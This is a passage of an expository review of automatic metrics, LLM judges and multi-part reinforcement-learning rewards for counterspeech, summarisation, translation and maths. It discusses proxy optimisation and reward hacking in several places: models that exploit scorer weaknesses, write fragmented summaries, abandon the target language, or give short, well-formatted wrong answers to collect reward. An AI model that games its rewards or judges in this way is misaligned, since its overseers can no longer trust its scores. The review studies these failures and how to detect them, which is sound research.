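| MoverScore | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.83 |

MoverScore, an embedding metric, measures how far one text's word vectors would have to move to match the other's. Sentence cosine similarity did worst on individual solutions, at 0.28. BERTScore was weak on individual solutions but ranked the systems well. On a larger set of 581 published cases, its system-level correlation with the judge was 0.97.

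A metric's high correlation with a judge would mean little if the judge gave higher grades to texts just because they resembled the reference in its prompt. Nagl and colleagues checked for this with 45 solutions written by people alone, people with AI help, or models. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing its origin. METEOR's correlation with their average grade was about 0.72, close to the judge's 0.76. The judge also tended to give lower grades than the reviewers to solutions that overlapped heavily with the reference, the opposite of what a bias toward reference-like text would produce.

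The sample is small, and reviewers' grades for the same solution differed by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. Combining solutions from three kinds of author may also have raised both correlations. Even so, the correlation for a simple word-matching formula was surprisingly close to that for a language model with a ten-part marking scheme.

Automatic metrics agreed only weakly with human markers on statistics questions. Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026), in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, had small language models answer 50 questions on topics such as probability and hypothesis testing. Human markers graded the final answer, the explanation and the reasoning. Kendall's τ with the weighted total of these grades was 0.10 for BLEU, 0.08 for sentence similarity and 0.02 for BERTScore. No metric exceeded 0.11 on any single criterion. For normally distributed scores, a τ of 0.11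 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.17, so the choice of correlation measure doesn't fully explain why agreement was lower here than in the legal results.

Nagarkar and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are far better than these metrics, but the advantage looks smaller when measured by average error. On a scale of 0 to 5, a DeepSeek model used as a judge missed the human total by 0.89 points on average, compared with 1.07 for BERTScore. However, average error is a poor test of ranking ability, because a scorer can keep its error low by giving every answer a typical grade. BERTScore, for example, had a low error despite a τ of almost zero. Some of the study's own models also served as the judges, and they could have favoured answers like their own.

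### When the kinds of scorer converge

The scorers agree most easily when some systems are clearly worse than others. In the CoARL table, all six scorers, including stance, give the same ranking of the four systems built or adapted specifically for counterspeech, from worst to best: GPS, QUARC, DialoGPT and CoARL. The legal systems also differed widely, with average grades from 38 to 69 out of 100. The scorers are less likely to agree on strong systems with different styles, which is the comparison that people choosing a generator usually care about.

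Reference-based metrics agree with judges and people when better answers use more of the reference's words. A German legal solution must cite particular provisions and work through their elements in a fixed order, so a solution that misses an issue usually lacks the words that go with it. In statistics, an answer can contain nearly all the right words and still be wrong because of one number. A good counterspeech reply may share almost no words with the reference. Agreement also depends on good references, and the volunteers in the retrieval study thought that study's references were poor.

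Scorers can agree on system averages because of a trait that is only weakly related to the quality of individual replies. In the Reddit study, systems that used more imperative verbs had higher average adequacy ratings, with a correlation of 0.93 across the seven systems. Among replies from the same system, correlations between such features of tone and the ratings never exceeded 0.20. A scorer that counted imperatives would have ranked the seven systems almost exactly as the ratings did, but it would have been nearly useless for choosing which reply to post.

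Length could produce the same kind of agreement. The versions that people preferred in the Reddit study produced 56 to 74 tokens per reply, while the others produced 12 to 19. Retrieval also made replies longer, at least for GPT-4o-mini, and the replies written with retrieval did better with METEOR, JudgeLM and the volunteers. People may value longer replies because they contain more explanation, which METEOR doesn't measure. Comparing replies of equal length would show how much of METEOR's agreement with people doesn't depend on length.

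## Combined rewards and what removing one component shows

A scorer can also supply the reward when a model learns to write replies by reinforcement learning. A good reply needs several qualities, so developers often add or average several scores into a combined reward. To see what each score contributes, they can retrain the model with that score removed, which is called a reward ablation. Hengle and colleagues used a combined reward for CoARL and ran a reward ablation on it.

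### CoARL's reward

The reward for a reply averages three terms:

r = [(1 − PC)/2 + AQ + (1 − T)] / 3

PC is the stance score, AQ is the argument-quality score, and T is the toxicity score. The first term rescales stance from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, so that opposition gets a higher score. Toxicity is subtracted from 1 so that politeness also gets a higher score.

The formula as printed is slightly different. Its factor of one third applies only to the stance term, so quality and low toxicity each count three times as much as stance. The surrounding text twice describes the reward as an average, so the printed version is probably a misplaced bracket. If the training code followed it, though, CoARL learned from a reward that mostly ignored stance. These two invented replies show the difference:

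| Reply | Stance | Quality | Toxicity | Average of three terms | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and a little rude | −0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | **0.85** | 1.92 |
| Polite, with no clear side | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.78 | **2.03** |

The printed formula scores the reply that hardly opposes anything above the firm one, while the average reverses that order. Even under the average, politeness and good phrasing can make up for a weak stance, because no quality has a minimum score.

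Hengle and colleagues define the stance term's first input as the "instruction-formatted" hate speech. Taken literally, this means that during training the stance classifier's topic was the whole instruction to write a reply, with the hateful message at the end. In the evaluation, the topic was the message alone.

Training also included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which already knew how to write counterspeech. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

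KL = Σ p(y) × log[p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability of a reply y under the starting model, and q(y) is its probability under the model in training. If the two models agree completely, the result is 0. If the starting model gives two replies equal probability and the model in training produces the first 80 per cent of the time, the result is 0.22. Without such a penalty, a model can start producing strange text that happens to score well.

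The coefficient started at 0.03, and the software adjusted it during training. Hengle and colleagues don't report its final value or how far the model drifted from its starting point, so readers can't tell how strongly training optimized the reward.

### Where the gain came from

The reward is a plain average, so its mean over the test set follows from the averages in the results table:

| Term | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain | Share of total gain |
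|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, rescaled | 0.556 | 0.565 | 0.009 | 17% |
| Argument quality | 0.815 | 0.824 | 0.009 | 17% |
| One minus toxicity | 0.899 | 0.933 | 0.034 | 65% |
| Mean reward | 0.757 | 0.774 | 0.017 | |

Almost two thirds of the improvement came from lower toxicity scores, although toxicity had the least room to improve. The toxicity term moved about a third of the way to a perfect score, compared with 5 per cent for quality and 2 per cent for stance. With the weights in the printed formula, toxicity would account for 74 per cent of the improvement.

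The stance gain is especially small. If the classifier had scored every reply either −1 or 1, the gain would equal 27 of the 2,960 test replies switching from one score to the other.

### CoARL's ablation rows

Hengle and colleagues retrained the model three times, each time without one of the rewards. For stance and toxicity, lower is better.

| Version | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore | Stance | Quality | Toxicity |
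|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rewards | 0.221 | 0.244 | 0.876 | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 |
| Without toxicity reward | 0.220 | 0.244 | 0.874 | −0.130 | 0.823 | 0.107 |
| Without quality reward | 0.217 | 0.232 | 0.868 | −0.129 | 0.804 | 0.076 |
| Without stance reward | 0.215 | 0.239 | 0.865 | −0.107 | 0.815 | 0.071 |
| No reinforcement learning | 0.220 | 0.249 | 0.868 | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 |

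Removing each reward worsened the score it was meant to improve. Toxicity rose from 0.067 to 0.107, quality fell from 0.824 to 0.804, and stance moved from −0.130 to −0.107. Each score after removal is slightly worse than that of the model with no reinforcement learning. Optimizing for two of the qualities may slightly worsen the third, or the differences from that model may be noise.

However, the rewards are not entirely independent. Without the stance reward, the quality score was 0.815, the same as before reinforcement learning, even though the model was still rewarded for quality. Removing the quality reward left the stance score almost unchanged. The quality model's training labels favour arguments with a clear stance, so the stance reward may have raised both scores. The paper's text describes trade-offs between the rewards, but they don't match these rows.

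The reference-based metrics barely changed. ROUGE-L stayed between 0.215 and 0.221, and METEOR was highest without reinforcement learning. The training therefore didn't push the replies far from the wording of the human replies. This rules out a collapse into gibberish, but tone or content could have changed slightly without affecting these metrics.

Hengle and colleagues report no repeat training runs or confidence intervals. The average scores still place some limits on the uncertainty, because a bounded score with a known average has a maximum possible spread. If the 2,960 replies are independent and the scores are as spread out as possible, the 95 per cent margins for the difference between two versions are about 0.014 for toxicity, 0.020 for quality and 0.051 for stance. The effect of reinforcement learning on toxicity (0.034) is well above its margin, but the effects on quality (0.009)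 and stance (0.018) are below theirs. The real margins are probably narrower, but readers would need the individual scores to calculate them.

These margins cover only the choice of test replies. Two training runs with identical settings can also produce different models, because the order of the examples and the replies sampled during training vary. In another row, a version that skipped CoARL's first stage, in which the model learns to explain hateful statements, had a toxicity score of 0.124. That is higher than the score for the model with no reinforcement learning, although the skipped stage has no obvious connection to politeness. Learning to explain hate speech may make replies less toxic, or scores may differ by a few hundredths between runs.

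### Why the pattern is ambiguous

The ablation is good evidence that the toxicity reward lowered the toxicity score. The evidence that the other two rewards moved their scores is weaker, though both scores moved in the intended direction. It is harder to establish whether the replies improved, because each score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality wanted. Training can improve a proxy without an equal improvement in that quality, which is called proxy optimisation.

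Suppose a model replies to a message about Muslims with "Muslims are our neighbours and deserve respect." A toxicity classifier that reacts to the names of groups might score this reply at 0.15 and "Everyone deserves respect" at 0.02. Training then shifts the model towards the second reply, which lowers the toxicity score even though the first reply was not abusive and the second is vaguer. If the developers remove the toxicity reward and retrain, the model names Muslims again and the score rises. The ablation table would look the same if the reward had stopped the model from insulting people, so the table can't show which of these changes occurred.

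The evaluation of CoARL can't distinguish these cases because its scorers were not independent of the rewards. Detoxify produced both the toxicity scores and the toxicity reward, and the stance and quality rewards came from close copies of the models that scored stance and quality in the evaluation. If CoARL learned to exploit a weakness in a reward model, the corresponding scorer probably had the same weakness.

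### The preprint's human comparison

The preprint has the best evidence that the replies improved. Hengle and colleagues asked their evaluators to rank replies from CoARL, from the same model before reinforcement learning, and from few-shot GPT-3.5. In the published paper, they dropped the earlier version of the model from the human evaluation and added DialoGPT and GPT-4. The table shows how often CoARL won, as a percentage.

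| Comparison | Makes sense on its own | Grammar and fluency | Contextual relevance | Argumentative effectiveness | Matches requested type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoARL against its earlier version (preprint) | 74 | 60 | 72 | 81 | 68 |
| CoARL against GPT-3.5 (preprint) | 58 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 74 |
| CoARL against GPT-3.5 (published) | 60 | 31 | 55 | 38 | 68 |

Human evaluators preferred the reinforced model on every criterion, including 81 per cent of the time on effectiveness. Human judgments played no part in the reward, so the model can't have learned to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses directly. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence that more than the scores improved.

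One reason for caution is that the result against GPT-3.5 on effectiveness changed from 62 per cent in the preprint to 38 per cent in the published paper. These figures add up to 100, so someone may have recorded one of them the wrong way round. The other criteria don't follow this pattern, so the evaluators may instead have ranked a new set of replies. Neither version explains the change or gives the number of comparisons.

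CoARL's 81 per cent win rate over the unreinforced model is also surprisingly high, given that its average quality score was only 0.009 higher. In the published study, CoARL beat DialoGPT on effectiveness only 58 per cent of the time. If people's preferences were consistent across the two studies, DialoGPT would beat the unreinforced model about three quarters of the time, but those two models have nearly the same quality scores (0.811 and 0.815) and toxicity scores (0.106 and 0.101). Either the automatic scores fail to capture a large difference between them, or the two human studies are inconsistent. The 81 per cent figure makes it more likely that the improvement is real, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

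### Adding rewards one at a time

Researchers can also start with no rewards and add one, instead of removing rewards from a full set. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, did this with MisinfoCorrect, a system that answers false claims about COVID-19 vaccines on Twitter. Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores. Three classifiers score politeness, refutation (whether the reply rejects the claim) and evidence. The other two scores are fluency, measured by how predictable the text is to the language model GPT-2, and similarity to the original post.

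| Version | Politeness | Refutation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 0.874 | 0.831 | 0.693 |
| Politeness reward only | 0.953 | 0.724 | 0.627 |
| Refutation reward only | 0.794 | 0.968 | 0.623 |
| Evidence reward only | 0.853 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| All rewards | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.723 |

In this table, each reward again raised its own score, but a model rewarded only for politeness refuted false claims less than one with no rewards. This drawback is hard to see in CoARL's table. With all the rewards together, every score was better than at the start but lower than with its own reward alone.

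The same classifiers provided the rewards and evaluated the results. The paper's remaining two columns, fluency and relevance, measure properties that the full reward also covered, so no column in the table provides an independent check. The refutation classifier is also not especially accurate, with an F1 of 0.80 in tests, so the gain from 0.831 to 0.930 in its scores could include many replies that it misclassified.

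Human raters saw a much smaller difference than the automatic scores suggest. He et al. compared replies from MisinfoCorrect with replies from DialoGPT, which is probably the version with no rewards, since the two have identical scores. Two people judged each of 50 pairs, and the analysis kept the 41 on which they agreed. They preferred MisinfoCorrect in 15 pairs and DialoGPT in 11, and rated the other 15 as equal. A split of 15 to 11 could easily be chance, but 50 pairs are too few to show that the rewards did nothing.

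### Human ratings for every version

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, collected human ratings for each version of the reward, which the other two studies lack. Their system rewrites hostile or overheated arguments from online debates. The reward combines a classifier's judgement of whether the rewrite is appropriate with its BERTScore similarity to the original. They trained four versions that weighted the two scores differently and tested them on 225 arguments. They also hired people to write alternatives to the same arguments.

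Raters scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, similarity and fluency. In a separate task they compared rewrites in pairs, which gave each version an average rank from 1 (best) to 6.

| Version | Classed as appropriate | Appropriateness, human | Similarity, human | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| More weight on similarity | 37% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
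| Equal weights | 83% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| More weight on appropriateness | 93% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Appropriateness only | 96% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
| Human rewrites | 77% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

With equal weights, the share of rewrites that the classifier accepted rose from 62 to 83 per cent, while the human rating for appropriateness fell slightly, from 3.22 to 3.15. This is an example of proxy optimisation. Readers of an ablation table without the human ratings would have judged that version a clear success.

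In the other rows, human ratings also rose when training put most or all of the weight on appropriateness, and raters preferred the version with the highest classifier score. The classifier was a useful reward but a poor measure of how much had changed. It also rated two of the trained versions above the human rewrites, while people rated them below. BERTScore did better, ranking all five versions of the model in the same order as the human similarity ratings.

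Combining scores made the mismatch between automatic scores and human ratings worse. Ziegenbein and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of appropriateness, similarity and fluency for each version, once from automatic scores and once from human ratings. The version with equal weights ranked first of six by the automatic mean and last by the human mean.

The evaluation classifiers were not independent of the reward here either. The reward used one of five classifiers trained on different portions of the same data, and the evaluation used whichever of the five had not been trained on the argument being scored. This prevents memorised arguments from affecting the evaluation, but the five classifiers probably share many weaknesses.

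Removing the similarity reward also caused a problem that is not visible in the average rank. Some raters noticed that rewrites, especially of short arguments, had neutralised or even reversed the original position, for instance by changing "not" to "is". The raters were judging as readers, and a writer whose argument had been reversed would presumably rank the versions differently.

### When removing a reward improves a score

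In CoARL's table, no removal produces a clear improvement. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025), in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*, found many. They trained small Llama models on scientific argumentation, with tasks such as finding the claims in a grant abstract or writing a rebuttal to a peer review. Their reward had four components:

- answer, for matching the correct label or reference text
- faithfulness, for reasoning that is consistent with the answer, as judged by a natural language inference model
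- attribution, for reasoning that draws on the source text
- format, for using the required structure

They multiplied the total by a factor that fell towards zero if the reasoning was too short. Using little of the source also lowered this factor, but by no more than half. These are some of the results for the one-billion-parameter model, in per cent for the first four columns and on a scale of 0 to 100 for ROUGE-L:

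| Version | Claim detection, accuracy | Claim detection, F1 | Evidence detection, accuracy | Evidence detection, F1 | Rebuttals, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four rewards | 84.8 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 43.2 | 14.8 |
| Without answer | 61.5 | 66.7 | 51.5 | 22.7 | 7.7 |
| Without attribution | 59.0 | 83.4 | 99.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 |
| Without format | 75.5 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 32.4 | 19.7 |
| Without faithfulness | 99.0 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 33.3 | 20.7 |

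The answer reward was essential, but removing the faithfulness reward improved four of the five columns. Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona suspect that models without this constraint exploit weaknesses in the metrics. They are almost certainly right about evidence detection. About 98 per cent of the test sentences are irrelevant to the claim they are paired with, so a model can get nearly perfect accuracy by always answering "irrelevant". Its F1 would then be almost 100 on that label and 0 on the other two, for an average of about 33, which matches the table.

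That explanation fits claim detection less well, because accuracy and F1 both rose sharply. The faithfulness reward may have competed with the answer reward, so that removing it let training optimize more for correct answers. For rebuttals, the answer reward is ROUGE-L, so a higher ROUGE-L is weak evidence of a better rebuttal.

Chance may also have had a large effect on the ablation results. The main results come from three training runs and have error bars, but the ablation tables give a single figure for each version. Another table in the paper appears to show the same small model with all four rewards, perhaps after a different amount of training. Its accuracy there is 95.5 per cent on claim detection, compared with 84.8 in the ablations, and 47.0 per cent on classifying evidence, compared with 68.8. If results with the same rewards can differ by about 11 and 22 points, many of the differences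 between ablation rows may have little to do with the removed reward.

Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona kept the faithfulness reward anyway because, they argue, it reduces logical errors. This is a reasonable choice, but the ablation can't support or undermine it, because the table only shows how much the reward lowers scores on other measures. No column measures whether the reasoning is sound.

### An ablation that would be informative

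CoARL's three rewards can be used in eight combinations, from none to all three. Training a model with each would combine the approach of Hengle and colleagues, who removed one reward at a time, with that of He and colleagues, who added one. It would show, for example, whether the quality reward raises quality only when the stance reward is also present.

Removing a term from an average also changes the weights of the others. If the developers average the two remaining terms, each weight rises from a third to a half. If they keep the weights at a third, the total reward shrinks relative to the drift penalty. Ziegenbein and colleagues' study has the same problem, because dropping similarity doubled the weight on appropriateness. Replacing the removed score with a constant keeps the other weights unchanged. Reporting each version's final KL divergence would show whether some versions simply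 moved further from the starting model.

Each combination needs several training runs. If toxicity varied between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.014. A gap of 0.034 would then be fairly convincing, but one of 0.006 would be indistinguishable from noise. With five runs per version, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.006. Eight combinations would take 40 runs, but only the reinforcement stage has to be repeated, and CoARL's training ran on a single graphics processor.

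The evaluation should include held-out judges, which are scorers that played no part in training or in choosing which version to keep. Perspective API would be a poor choice for checking Detoxify because both learned from Jigsaw's labels. A language model that reads both the hateful message and the reply would be a more independent choice, provided its ratings agree with people's on a sample of replies. The judges should also cover qualities that none of the rewards target, such as relevance, factual accuracy and whether the reply names the group it defends. A model that learned to answer every message with "Everyone deserves respect" would do badly on these.

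People should then rate replies from every version without knowing which version produced them. Separate questions about opposition, argument and abuse would match the three rewards. About 200 independent comparisons are usually enough to detect a 60–40 preference between two versions, while a 55–45 preference takes about 800. Abusive replies are rare, so a random sample may contain hardly any. Raters can judge extra replies with high toxicity scores, as they did for Welbl and colleagues, if the analysis corrects for the oversampling.

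With all three kinds of evidence, the effect of removing a reward becomes easier to interpret:

| Score from the training reward | Held-out judge | Human ratings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The reward improved the replies |
| Worse | No change | No change | The model exploited the reward's scorer |
| Worse | Worse | No change | The two scorers share a weakness |
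| Worse | No change | Worse | The held-out judge misses a real improvement |

A finding of no change is convincing only if the study is large enough to detect a change of the expected size. The results should also include a row for human-written replies, as Ziegenbein and colleagues included one for human rewrites. If a trained model beats the human replies on the automatic scores but not in the ratings, the automatic scores overstate its quality.

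## How training on a score weakens it as evidence

Researchers usually check a scorer against human ratings of ordinary texts. Training a model on that scorer changes the texts the model writes, and the earlier check doesn't cover the new ones. For example, longer counterspeech replies may ordinarily be better because they explain more, so a scorer that rewards length would agree with people. A model trained on that scorer could learn to write replies far longer than any in the check, at lengths where extra words only make a reply worse.

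### Choosing the best of n candidates

The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score is the text's true quality plus a random error:

score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a random sample, score and quality then have a correlation of 0.71, which is higher than most judges have reached on counterspeech. These are the averages for the chosen text:

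| Candidates | Score | Quality | Error | Quality if the scorer has a rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −0.42 |

The error in the winning candidate's score grows with the number of candidates, n, because a candidate can win by being good or by being overrated. Quality still improves, but only half as much as the score.

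In the last column, the score also has a flaw that gives one text in 1,000 an 8, which ordinary candidates almost never reach, although the text's quality is −2. In a random sample, this lowers the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.68, so a validation study would probably miss it. But a set of 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such text, and the chosen text is then worse on average than one picked at random. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse by making highly rewarded kinds of text more common.

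*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes both effects as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Selecting for normally distributed error makes a score too optimistic but can't lower quality. Quality falls only if there is another cause, such as texts unlike those the scorer learned from.

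### From ROUGE to learned rewards

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) was an early demonstration that training on ROUGE weakens it as evidence. The paper compared three ways of training a model to summarise news articles: imitating human summaries, reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a mixture of the two. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

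| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE often ended its summaries in fragments. One summary of a motor race trails off with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. Each fragment adds words that may match the reference, and ROUGE does not penalize unfinished sentences. The model trained on a mixture of the two objectives got the best human ratings and still scored higher on ROUGE than the imitation model, so even a flawed reward can help if another objective keeps the text readable.

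Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, instead used a reward model, a learned judge that predicts which of two summaries people will prefer. They optimised language models against it to different degrees and had people compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people preferred the models' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as the reward rose.

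A score can also become less informative when no model is trained on it. In the same study, ROUGE agreed with people on about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50 per cent, the level expected by chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback. The reward models agreed with people on 62 per cent of comparisons between the latter summaries. The remaining differences between those summaries may have had little to do with the word overlap that ROUGE measures.

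Training on a learned score can still improve a model's summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback over the human references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger trained by imitation.

### How far a model can move

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised language models against those. They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised model from the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The true reward R followed these formulas:

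best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the true reward R rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains fade. R peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. It would lose the whole gain at d = 5, which would take roughly 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning can reach a much larger distance d because every update starts from the already changed model. However, the same distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

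Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. One weakness of the study is that the stand-in may share errors with the smaller models, which would hide some of the damage.

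*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. The paper uses GPT-4's verdicts as the stand-in.

How far a model can safely move depends on how much human data the reward model had. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward. Leaving out a factor for how widely each comparison applies, it is roughly:

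gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log M})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. In experiments over that range, with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters, the best true reward followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fit almost as well.

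### When a metric chooses the translations

Translation researchers encounter the same problem without reinforcement learning. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls it metric interference, the use of the same metric, or a related one, both to shape a system's output and to evaluate it. In one experiment, a model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and a metric selected the one most similar to the others. COMET, XCOMET and BLEURT are trained metrics, while chrF counts shared character sequences.

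| Metric used for selection | COMET | XCOMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.22 | 87.27 | 72.89 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 87.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 87.61 | 74.33 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Translations selected with COMET or BLEURT scored highest on the metric used to select them. Scores on XCOMET, a metric related to COMET, also rose, while scores on the overlap metrics fell by three to five points. The table alone isn't enough to tell which metrics are right, since overlap metrics also penalise good paraphrases. But in WMT's 2024 competition, a system that selected translations with COMET ranked first for all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings.

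Selecting outputs with an LLM judge inflated that judge's scores too. When Prometheus 2 was used to select Chinese–English translations, its average rating rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78. The effects were milder when a metric was used only to filter the training data. Most metrics then scored filtering above random selection, but they differed on which filter was best.

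A common precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for selection. This helps only to the extent that the two metrics make different errors. In the best-of-n example, suppose that two judges share half of their error variance because they were trained on similar labels. Choosing the best of 100 texts with the first judge raises true quality by 1.77 and the shared error by 0.89. The second judge's scores therefore rise by 2.66, overstating the improvement by 0.89, even though that judge wasn't used for selection. The second judge is only partly held out, as Perspective probably is when used to check Detoxify.

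The competition data support this concern. Pombal and colleagues measured how well metrics agreed with human ratings when comparing the COMET-selected system with its rivals. COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828, while three other trained metrics reached about 0.82 and chrF only 0.60, so switching to any one of them would not have made the comparison more accurate.

LLM judges used as rewards can fail more severely. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on the verdicts of small Qwen judges. Their scores from those judges kept rising, but their scores from a much larger held-out judge eventually fell. The fall was smaller when the training judge reasoned before scoring. Texts that exploit a judge can look normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against LLM judges of maths problems earned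 rewards with ordinary wrong solutions.

### When one of several rewards dominates

Rewards with equal weights can still influence training unequally. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, has a model write a group of answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's average total from each answer's total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages that answer.

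Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that the most variable rewards dominate the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is:

σᵢ / √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the summed reward are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has almost no effect on training. MO-GRPO standardises each reward within the group before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. CoARL's training may have had a similar imbalance, since its stance, quality and toxicity scores could have varied by very different amounts.

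To test their method, Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with BLEURT rewarding accuracy and a second model rewarding readability.

| Training | BLEURT | Reading difficulty (lower is better) | Output not in Chinese | GPT-4o-mini's preference over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | −2.44 | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | −2.98 | 68.7% | 33.2% |
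| MO-GRPO | 0.71 | −2.55 | 5.6% | 71.7% |

With GRPO, the model mostly stopped producing Chinese because text in other languages got better readability scores. BLEURT fell by only 0.07, which is little sign of this failure. In a Japanese version of the test, one supposed translation was a simplified English sentence with a readability score of 0.99.

When Ichihara and colleagues added a penalty for output that wasn't Chinese, GRPO worked almost as well as MO-GRPO. GPT-4o-mini picked GRPO's translations over the original model's 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for MO-GRPO's. Standardising rewards can also leave a model with little to learn. In a test with two conflicting rewards, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues collected no human ratings.

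Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply nearly the same correction in *GDPO*. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to call software tools, the correction raised its accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over five training runs. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that standardising still implicitly weights the rewards, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

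Standardising also doesn't help much when one reward is easier to get. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve maths problems within a length limit, and halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On AIME, a mathematics competition, this raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The equivalent for counterspeech would be to reward politeness only in replies that oppose the hateful message.

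A combined reward can mislead even if each of its parts is accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on maths with equal rewards for correctness, format and length. Within five training steps, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 per cent. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points.

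Their remedy, AMRP, keeps shifting weight towards rewards that lag, fluctuate or stop improving. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 55.9 per cent before training, 37.5 with fixed equal weights and 60.7 with AMRP. Fixed weights that counted correctness twice as much as each other reward gave only 45.9. The equally weighted model nevertheless had a higher average over the three scores than the AMRP model, 75.4 against 66.8, so choosing between them on that average alone would have meant picking the much less accurate model.

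### What the remedies achieve

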